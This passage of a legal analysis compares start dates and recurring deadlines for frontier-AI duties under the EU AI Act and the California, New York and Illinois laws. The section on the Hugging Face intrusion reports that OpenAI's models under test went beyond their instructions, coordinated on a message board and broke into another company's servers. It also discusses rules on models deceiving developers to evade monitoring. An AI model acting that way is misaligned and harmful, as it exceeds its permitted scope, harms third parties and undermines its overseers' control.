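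Article 111(3)'s purpose also weakens the case for giving the heavily retrained successor the extra two years. The extra time makes sense for work that a developer had already finished when the duties began, but less so for months of training done afterwards, when the developer knew which records to keep. The generous reading is much easier to defend for the minor September update, because otherwise a provider would lose the two years by fixing a small fault in an old model.

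Two further cases have no clear answer. Some developers continue pre-training an existing model on a large new body of data, which could count as either a second "foundational" run or a later development of the first. A legacy model might also first pass the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk through training done in 2026. Read literally, Article 111(3) postpones all the Act's obligations for that model, including the new systemic-risk duties, which would be odd because the model has just become more dangerous.

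A company that substantially modifies another company's legacy model gets no extension. It becomes the provider of the modified version and must produce the required documents immediately, though only for its own modifications. Its summary covers the data it added and links to the original model's summary "where available". The original summary may not exist until August 2027, in which case readers would have no summary of the data used in the first and far larger stage of training until then.

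Outsiders usually cannot tell which releases share a pre-training run. In its August 2026 post *Enforcement day is here!*, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin noted that OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers reasoned that one summary might be enough if Luna was the base for Sol. They could not tell whether it was, and decided to treat such models as separate in future.

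### Did GPT-5 miss the cut-off?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duties began. If it was a new model, its training summary was due that day, because the Commission's notice requires providers to publish the summary by the time they place the model on the market.

OpenAI published one sentence about the training data, in the model's system card. The sentence, quoted in Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, 2025), lists the sources as public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users, human trainers and researchers. This is far less than the template requires, with no data sizes, dataset names, domains or collection dates.

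Euractiv reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 appeared to lack both the training-data summary and a copyright policy, according to *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data* (2026). Uuk covered the concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* in mid-September. By January 2026, the Commission was questioning whether leading developers complied with the rules on training data, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*. In March, Blankvoort and Pandit (2026) still found no summary from any major provider.

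OpenAI's first known summary of training content is for GPT-5.5 and is not a late summary for GPT-5. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026), which evaluates the summary, dates it to 26 June 2026. The evaluation lists GPT-5.5's release date as 7 August 2025, which is GPT-5's release date. GPT-5.5 was released on 23 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026).

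OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2*, dated 30 July 2026, does not cover GPT-5 either. It applies only to GPT-5.2 and later releases in the same lifecycle, and OpenAI states in it that GPT-5.2 is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI also lists GPT-5 as a source of synthetic training data. The template calls for a link to the summary of any such model where one is available, and OpenAI gives none.

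*GPAI Training Transparency*, a running list by the AI Accountability Lab, does not include GPT-5 among either the models with a summary or those missing one. GPT-5's absence from the missing summaries does not show that OpenAI published one, because the researchers call that list preliminary. The list does include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, both released on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5.

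OpenAI's best defence would be that GPT-5 was built from the pre-training run of a model it had already released in the EU. Under the lifecycle approach, OpenAI would then have until August 2027 to publish a summary for GPT-5. OpenAI says the opposite about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The absence of a GPT-5 summary would fit either this defence or non-compliance equally well. Without evidence of an older pre-training run, the natural conclusion is that the summary was due on 7 August 2025 and that OpenAI did not publish it.

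OpenAI's signature on the Code of Practice does not change this. The Commission promised patience over commitments under the Code, but its *General FAQ* treats the training summary separately. The template is mandatory and is the only guidance for the summary, while the Code covers other duties, such as the copyright policy. The promise therefore did not formally extend to a missing summary, though the AI Office may have been just as patient about it in practice.

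There is no official ruling on whether GPT-5 was a new model. The Commission questioned leading developers' disclosures in general, but by early December 2026 it had opened no proceedings that would require it to decide this.

### Is it worth releasing early or retiring a model?

Providers that released a model before the cut-off got two extra years to comply, but the practical advantage was closer to one year, because the Commission could not punish even providers of new models until August 2026. Legacy status therefore protects a provider from fines mainly between August 2026 and August 2027. After that, it only allows the provider to leave justified gaps in the training summary, which helps companies with poor records most.

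The releases of August 2025 suggest that the benefit of legacy status was not enough to change the largest developers' plans. OpenAI and Anthropic released three models between them in the first week after the cut-off. If either had valued legacy status highly, it would have had a strong reason to launch a few days sooner. The models may not have been ready, but the timing does not suggest a rush to beat the cut-off. California's law has no clause for older models, so it offered no comparable reward for launching early.

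Keeping an old model's name brings no legal advantage, as OpenAI's filings show. The company declares GPT-5.2 a new model, although the name suggests a small update. However, a developer that keeps an old pre-training run may be able to go on improving the model without losing the 2027 deadline. For a leading developer, postponing some paperwork seems a poor reason to compete with an ageing base model. A smaller company that mainly fine-tunes might find the option more attractive. Either would also have to defend its claim to the later deadline, as the AI Office has been able to demand training records since August 2026.

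Retiring a model before August 2027 is the more realistic way to avoid the work. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, and may want to anyway once customers have moved to a successor. Article 111(3) leaves unclear whether this ends the duty. Its wording covers models that "have been placed on the market", which includes models later withdrawn. Copyright holders also have the same interest in a model's training data after the model is withdrawn. But the Commission's strongest remedies, restriction and recall, achieve little against a model that is no longer on sale, and the AI Office is small and has more urgent cases.

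Retiring a model also helps less if a later version from the same pre-training run is still on sale in August 2027, because the provider still has to describe that run's training data. To avoid the disclosure, it would have to withdraw every version built on the run.

The disclosure itself has also placed little burden on developers so far. The AI Accountability Lab found that published summaries mention none of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. If a developer can publish a summary that vague without a penalty, it has little reason to withdraw a profitable model to avoid writing one. This would change if the Commission started requiring the full list of domains.

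The legacy models most likely to be in use in August 2027 are those with open weights, because a developer can stop distributing the files but cannot recall copies already downloaded. Microsoft has already published summaries for many of its open Phi models, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, although none of these summaries was due before August 2027. Their quality may be poor. The AI Accountability Lab gave the summary for Phi-4, a model from 2024, a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, the only F in its table.

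## California: one start date and recurring deadlines

SB 53's duties and penalties both took effect on 1 January 2026, without the EU's staged start. Most deadlines since then have depended on when a company releases a model, how it schedules its reports or whether a safety incident occurs.

### Why the law began 94 days after signing

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The bill doesn't specify a start date, which is normal in California because the state constitution sets the date for most bills, as the National Law Review explains. California's *Government Code section 9600* restates the rule that a statute from a regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period that begins with enactment. For SB 53, that period ended on 28 December 2025, so the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

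Despite that margin, a signature a week later probably would not have delayed the law until 2027. Bills that the Legislature passes in the first year of its two-year session, before the long recess, take effect on the following 1 January, according to California Globe.

The 94 days therefore had nothing to do with how long a developer needs to write a safety framework. They were much shorter than the year between the EU AI Act's entry into force and its first duties for GPAI models. But large developers that already had a voluntary framework only had to check it against the ten topics in California's Act and fill the gaps. Writing one from scratch was harder, but few large frontier developers can have needed to.

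### What the Attorney General could enforce from the first day

The penalty clause, section 22757.15, has no start date of its own, so it took effect together with the duties. It exposes a large frontier developer to a civil penalty for any of four breaches:

- failing to publish or send a required document that complies with the Act
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about how it follows its framework
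- failing to report a critical safety incident
- failing to comply with its own framework

The text passed by the California Legislature has no cure period, but it excuses a false statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That defence covers only statements, so it would not help a company that had no framework on its website. Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could impose a smaller one for a framework published two days late.

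The Act leaves open what counts as one violation. For a framework missing for 100 days, the maximum penalty is $1 million if the whole period is a single violation and $100 million if each day is a separate one. New York and Illinois avoid this problem for their disclosure statements by setting a daily penalty.

The Office of Emergency Services can make rules about which federal incident-reporting standards a developer may follow instead of California's, but the Act gives it no power to write detailed rules for frameworks or transparency reports. The start date therefore did not depend on a regulator's guidance, and developers had to decide for themselves what a compliant framework or report looks like.

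Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 gives California no special powers to demand documents or test models, so the state has to rely on investigative powers from other laws.

### The recurring deadlines

| Document or action | Who owes it | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Qualifying as a large frontier developer | 1 January 2026 for companies that already qualified | Public, on the company's website |
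| Review of the framework | Large frontier developers | Passage of time | At least once a year | None |
| Changed framework and justification | Large frontier developers | A material modification | Within 30 days | Public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Before or at deployment | Public |
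| Summary of internal-use risk | Large frontier developers | Passage of time | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| Urgent disclosure | All frontier developers | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

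A developer that published its framework on 1 January 2026 must review it by about the end of the year. The developer does not have to change the framework or announce the review, so if the framework stays the same, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the review took place.

The 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework runs from the date of the change. A developer could relax a safety threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 2 June and publish the changed framework on 1 July. The transparency report for that model would still be due on 2 June. It would have to summarise the risk assessments done under the framework, so a careful reader might notice the change before the framework is published. The Act does not define a "material" modification.

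Most of the uncertainty about transparency reports is over what counts as a *substantially modified* model, which the Act doesn't define either. Instead, a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is big enough to require a report. It could, for example, count only updates that increase a model's dangerous capabilities, and release routine improvements without a report. But it can face a penalty if it doesn't follow the criteria it has published.

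A developer *deploys* a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software. Access given mainly to help develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally or send it to outside safety testers without publishing a report, but it must publish one before offering a commercial preview to even a small group of customers.

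The confidential summaries cover risks from that internal use. On the default schedule, the first summary would have been due around the end of March 2026, but a developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The Office has no explicit power to reject a schedule. Developers must summarise "any assessment" of these risks, so a company could read the law as requiring nothing in a quarter when it made no assessment. That reading is limited by the company's duty to describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, and to follow that description.

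Incident deadlines run from the date of discovery. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident on 3 March, its report is due by 18 March, even if the incident began in January. The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, and nothing in the Act suggests that calling the police replaces the later report to the Office. A developer can amend its first report if it learns more, so it has little reason to delay filing until it fully understands the incident.

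### Models released before 2026

The framework duty applies to older models because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and sets no cut-off date for the training. The duty to report incidents also covers all of a developer's frontier models.

Suppose a large developer released a frontier model in June 2025. On 1 January 2026, the developer needed a published framework that covered the model, but it did not need a transparency report. If it fixed a small fault in February, it probably still did not need a report. If it released a substantially modified version in March, a report on that version was due by the day of release. If it finished training a second model in December 2025 but released it to customers on 2 January 2026, it needed a report by that day, because deployment triggers the requirement.

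California's rules give the public less information than the EU's about old models that stay unchanged, which may never need a report, but more about the changes companies later make to old models. Under the EU's lifecycle approach, a heavily retrained model may keep its 2027 deadline, while in California the same retraining could trigger a report immediately.

The framework requirement may also be weaker for old models than it sounds, because the Act lists subjects that a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A company could state in its framework that it reassesses a model only after a major change, and it would then comply with the Act without testing its 2025 models again.

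### Why the Hugging Face intrusion was not reportable

The incident-reporting rule had its first public test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents found a message board and used it to coordinate, and that 700 of them joined the attack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

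The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

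The first and third require a death or injury. The second requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, the thresholds in the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that only the fourth could apply to the Hugging Face attack. An incident must meet every part of the fourth to qualify, and LawAI concludes that the attack may meet one or more of them.

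The exception for evaluations would not clearly have helped OpenAI. Its models had instructions to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers, as KQED reports. A test of hacking skill also differs from a test designed to make a model deceive its developer. It is harder to say whether the models deceived OpenAI or only exploited a technical weakness, and whether their behaviour showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the text, though a court might disagree about the fourth category.

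OpenAI responded on 21 August by asking California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor such models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 already covers models before release. The Office's incident form must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and none of the four categories requires a model to be on sale. The main obstacle was the harm threshold, so extending the law to earlier stages of development would achieve little unless that threshold were lowered.

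Even a lower threshold would not guarantee a quick report, because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers an incident, so poor monitoring postpones the deadline. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing.

### What the Office of Emergency Services has set up and received

The Act requires the Office to provide one channel for incident reports and another for confidential summaries of internal-use risk. It sets no separate date for either, so both were due on 1 January 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a secure portal that the Office now runs for both kinds of document, and which the public can also use to report incidents. The page gives no launch date, so it is unclear from the page whether the portal was ready when the duties began.

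The number of documents the Office has received is not public, and the documents are exempt from public-records requests. The Office may send incident reports to the Legislature and the Governor, but CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that even those copies may be redacted. Snow's testimony shows only that the Office did not think OpenAI owed it a report on the July attack. The testimony does not cover the quarterly summaries, which large developers should have been sending for months by then.

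The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a summary of how a company's own model might evade its controls could help an attacker, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether developers met the deadlines. The Office must limit access to internal-use documents to staff who need them, and the clause on sharing incident reports with other state bodies does not mention the summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing summary, but may not routinely learn that one is missing.

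Late in the first year, the state was still working out how to use the information developers disclose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists choices facing California at the start of implementation, including how to sort incident information and how detailed frameworks should be. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

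### The Attorney General's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. He then served the company with an investigative subpoena, which Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products are and that poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable". News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports an allegation of inadequate monitoring.

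These allegations alone do not make the lawsuit the first SB 53 case, because Bonta could sue over the same events under California's general laws against deceptive business practices. Those laws cover similar conduct, and SB 53 expressly leaves duties under other laws in place.

Even if Snow is right that the incident was not reportable, the Attorney General could still argue under SB 53 that OpenAI made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or that it failed to follow its own framework, which must cover cybersecurity and the risks of internal use. The framework argument may be more useful because it does not depend on how much damage the attack did. But it does depend on what OpenAI promised, and a vague framework would be difficult to breach.

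Bonta had been able to seek penalties since January, and outside groups had complained about some developers' compliance before the summer, but the investigation followed a widely reported attack. This fits a criticism made before the law took effect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the Act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The public learned the details of the July attack from OpenAI and outside investigators, not from a mandatory filing.

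### The deadlines in 2027 and possible changes

The Act also sets deadlines for the state itself, all of which begin on 1 January 2027.

| State body | What it owes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed | Yearly |
| Attorney General | Anonymised information about whistleblower reports | Yearly |
| Department of Technology | Recommendations on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer | Yearly |
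| Government Operations Agency | A plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Once, if the state funds the work |

The Act requires the first two reports "beginning January 1, 2027", which could mean on that day or during that year. The state's register of agency reports treats 1 January as the due date, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* records that date for the incident report. That report could provide the first official count of incidents under SB 53. But it covers only critical safety incidents, so it may omit the Hugging Face attack, the best-known AI incident of the year. The Act does not require a count of internal-use summaries.

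The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. The 10^26 threshold will stay until the Legislature changes it.

Wider changes are under discussion. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend amendments by 16 November, including one to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). On 18 November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the agencies' proposals: state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The agencies also want the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

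None of this is law yet, and when it applies could depend on the type of legislative session. An ordinary bill signed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028 at the earliest. Kuang reports that Newsom's order could lead to a special session, and statutes passed in one take effect on the 91st day after it adjourns. If a special session ended on 31 January 2027, developers would have to comply from 2 May, eight months sooner. Lawmakers could also pass an urgency statute, which takes effect immediately.

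## New York and Illinois: later and divided starts

New York and Illinois both start applying their laws on 1 January 2027, a year after California. Both states had considered earlier dates. The first version of New York's law would have applied to developers 90 days after the governor signed it, and an early Illinois draft required audits from 2027, whereas the final law requires them from 2028.

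### How New York's date moved

Both houses of the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but the bill didn't reach Governor Hochul until 9 December, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). She signed it ten days later. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and that the legislature had agreed to change it.

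New Yorkers call this kind of follow-up law a *chapter amendment*. The governor and legislature agree on changes to a bill she only partly likes, she signs the bill, and the legislature then passes the changes as a second bill. Here the second bill was S8828, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced on 8 January 2026. According to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the Assembly passed it on 11 March, and the governor received it on 20 March and signed it on 27 March.

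S8828 replaced almost the whole of the first text, including its start date.

| | First version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 19 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 |
| Start clause | The ninetieth day after the act becomes law | 1 January 2027 |
| Resulting start | 19 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time from signature to start | 90 days | 280 days |
| Main safety documents | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework and transparency report |

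The bill was to take effect 90 days after becoming law, so its start date depended on when the governor acted. If Hochul had received and signed it on the day it passed, New York's law would have started on 10 September 2025, before California's governor signed SB 53. Instead, New York's developers got an extra year and a law modelled on California's.

### Eight days in force

By a simple count of days, the first version took effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so it was probably in force from 19 to 26 March.

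The amendment then suspended the old rules from 27 March, because the section that changes the start date to 1 January 2027 took effect immediately (New York State Senate, 2026). The sections that repeal the old rules and add the new ones take effect on 1 January 2027, so the new rules replace the old ones on the day the old ones would have resumed. If the old rules had stayed in force, they would have applied for the rest of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a clause giving the start as 1 January 2027. A lawyer could still argue that rewriting the start clause doesn't stop a law already in force.

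The eight days probably made no practical difference. Both houses had approved the delay by 11 March, so any suit by the Attorney General over a protocol missing on 20 March would have enforced rules the legislature had already voted to replace.

The overlap explains how early accounts could give conflicting dates. Between December and March, a reader using the signed bill would have expected a March 2026 start, while one relying on the governor's agreement would have expected January 2027. Alston & Bird, a law firm, gave the 2027 date in January 2026 and noted that the final version was not yet out. Lawyers quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* compared a "Signed Act" with an "Amended Act", which differed in required documents as well as dates. A developer preparing from the December text would have started on a safety and security protocol,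 which only partly overlaps with a frontier AI framework.

### What New York adds on 1 January

Most of what a large developer must publish in New York is already on its website because of California's law. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical. New York's additions mostly concern what the state receives and how soon.

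From 1 January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement, so the statement works almost like a licence. A private company must list its current owners of 5% or more and any from the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

The state must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so anyone can look for a missing name. This makes the statement easier to check than California's confidential summaries. After notice and a hearing, the new office can itself impose the $1,000 daily penalty for a missing statement, but the Attorney General must go to court to seek the larger penalties.

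The 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident start when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. If its engineers learn enough to form that belief at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the report is due by 6 p.m. on Monday.

New York's shorter deadline brings reports in sooner, but the state uses the same four categories of incident as California. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been reportable in New York either.

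New York also closes two gaps in California's rules on internal-use summaries. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit them on any schedule other than quarterly. The office must also consider passing the summaries to the state's Attorney General, whereas California's Attorney General may not routinely learn that one is missing.

The office's power to write rules may matter most in the long run. The office can add reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident, if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. Developers may face further New York deadlines without another vote in the legislature. The duties already in the Act take effect without any new rules.

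### How ready the New York office is

New York's AI oversight office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). On 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the duties began, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman. Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, is the office's deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

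DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, 52 days before the deadline. A spokesperson would not say what the state would do to a company that failed to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Also on 10 November, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital funding.

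The Attorney General's office started later still. On 17 November Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She named Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

By early December, New York could take registrations but was still assembling the staff who would check developers' filings. The shortage matters less in January than it would have in the EU in August 2025, because only a handful of companies are large frontier developers and most of their documents are already public. A serious incident in the first weeks would be harder to handle, because a small staff would have to assess a report written within 72 hours.

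Money should be less of a constraint than it is for many new regulators, because large frontier developers pay the office's costs.

### Which Illinois duties start in 2027

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of which duties under the Illinois Act start in 2027 and which start in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the Act, puts "transparency reporting" and the audit in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties in 2027, and the framework and audit in 2028. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, most of the Act starts in 2027 and the audit in 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) has "many substantive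 compliance obligations" starting in 2028.

In the statute published by the Illinois General Assembly, only the framework and audit clauses give a start later than 1 January 2027.

| Duty | Section | Who owes it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement and fee | 18 | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency report | 10(c) | All frontier developers, with risk summaries from large ones | 1 January 2027 |
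| Summaries of internal-use risk | 10(e) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| No misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 10(f) | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports | 15 | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protections | 20 | All frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier AI framework | 10(a) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028 |
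| Independent audit | 10(d) | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large if that is later |

The layout of section 10 may explain McDermott's version. The section is headed "Frontier AI framework" and opens with "Beginning January 1, 2028", so a quick reader could apply that date to everything in it, including the rules on transparency reports. But the date is inside subsection (a), and subsection (d) repeats it for the audit, which would be unnecessary if the first date governed the whole section.

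In Illinois, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its frontier AI framework, but the state doesn't require a framework until 2028. A large developer could therefore argue that during 2027 Illinois requires only the basic report, without the risk summaries.

That argument looks weak. The Act defines a frontier AI framework as any documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks, whichever law required them. A large developer that follows California's law already has such a document, so it has assessments to summarise. The same definition could also lead to penalties before 2028. The penalty clause covers a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" and has no 2028 start date, so the Attorney General might try to use it in 2027 against a company that broke a framework written for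 California. The company would answer that the duty to comply is in subsection (a), which starts in 2028. That is the better reading, because a penalty normally requires a duty already in force.

The first public audit report could arrive well after January 2028. The Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from that date but sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer that hires its auditor in December 2028 might not receive the report until spring 2029. The audit covers only section 10, so the auditor would check the framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries but not whether the developer reported incidents on time.

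### Why Illinois held back the framework and the audit

Illinois added the delay while amending the bill in May 2026. The first version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May, did not delay the framework requirement and required audits from 1 January 2027. Its only standard for auditors was that they should follow "best practices". The replacement *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated 19 May, moved both duties to 2028 and added the disclosure statement.

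In between, senators had questioned who would do the audits. John Curran, the Senate's Republican leader, told a committee on 13 May that he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* that the later amendments followed requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. She doesn't specify which of them wanted the delay.

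The new text responded directly to Curran. An auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the audit's result.

TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, was still unconvinced on 20 May. Its representative, Ninia Linero, argued that private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules that accountants already know, but no comparable rules exist for judging whether a developer has managed catastrophic risk properly, so two competent auditors could disagree about the same company.

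Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that enough capable firms exist. He cited a "developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, alongside large international accounting firms (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). MultiState adds that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

Didech's reply answers the worry about the number of auditors better than the worry about standards. More time will help firms hire and train people, but the Act doesn't appoint anyone to write a standard or certify auditors. Unless an industry body or the federal government does so, the first auditors in 2028 will largely choose their own methods. But their task is narrower than Linero's objection suggests. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied with section 10, and much of that can be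 checked, such as whether the company published each report on time and followed its announced procedures. Assessing internal controls leaves more room for judgement.

Jeremy Kudon, of the startup coalition American Innovators Network, also objected to the cost, calling the audit an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. Startups with less than $500 million in revenue don't need an audit, which answers most of this objection for now. Kudon replied that the threshold would cover more companies as the industry grew.

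None of these arguments explains why the framework requirement was delayed, because a company doesn't need an outside auditor to write a framework. The most likely reason is convenience. The audit checks compliance with the framework, so starting both requirements on the same date meant that auditors would not have to examine a document Illinois did not yet require. The delay makes little difference to the public, since California and New York will both require large developers to publish frameworks in 2027. Illinois mainly loses a clear right for its Attorney General to sue over them that year.

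The bill then passed the Senate 52 to 5 on 21 May and the House 110 to 0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

### A model released in February 2027 under all four laws

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 releases a new model in the EU and throughout the United States on Wednesday 10 February 2027. It trained the model from scratch with more than 10^26 operations, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and has had a framework on its website since January 2026. Assume no federal challenge has changed the state dates.

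| What the company owes | To whom | By when | Can one document serve several laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statements | New York's DIGIT; Illinois's emergency management agency | 1 January 2027 | No. The contents are nearly the same, but each state has its own filing |
| Frontier AI framework | Public, for California and New York, and for Illinois from 2028 | Already online; any material change within 30 days | Yes, for all three states |
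| Transparency report | Public, for California, New York and Illinois | 10 February 2027 | Yes, if the risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services; DIGIT; Illinois's emergency management agency | Every three months, or on another permitted schedule | Yes, but the company must send it to each office |
| Notification of a model with systemic risk | AI Office | Within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, probably in 2026 | No |
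| Safety and Security Framework | AI Office | Already submitted; updated if the company changes it | Partly. It can share text with the state framework but must cover more risks |
| Model Report | AI Office | By release | Partly. It can share test results with the transparency report |
| Training summary | Public, on the EU template | 10 February 2027 | No |
| Technical documentation | Kept ready for the AI Office | 10 February 2027 | No, although it can reuse material from other documents |
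| Information for companies that build on the model | Those companies | 10 February 2027 | No, although it can reuse material from other documents |
| Copyright policy | Kept by the company | In place by 10 February 2027 | No |

The company can satisfy all three states on release day with a single model card written to the strictest version of each rule, which here means adding a machine-readable file of the risk summaries for Illinois. If McDermott's reading of the Illinois Act were right, the company could leave that file out until 2028, but it should include the file anyway because producing it costs much less than arguing the point in court.

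New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while Illinois requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. A framework detailed enough for New York should therefore also satisfy Illinois law.

The release doesn't require new disclosure statements, because those describe the company rather than its models. Illinois will require the company to renew its statement by January 2028 and New York by January 2029, or sooner if ownership or other details change.

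The EU documents are harder to merge with the American ones. The training summary has no counterpart in the three state laws. The company can reuse the tests behind the model card for the Model Report, but the report must also cover the EU's wider range of risks. Because the report is confidential, the company might include details that it would redact from a public card.

An incident would add more deadlines. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March the company learns that it has lost control of the model and that someone has been injured as a result. It must report to New York's DIGIT, the Illinois agency and the Illinois Attorney General by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to California's Office of Emergency Services by 16 March. If the incident also counts as serious under EU law, the company must tell the AI Office without undue delay. If there is an imminent risk of death or further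 serious injury, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday morning.

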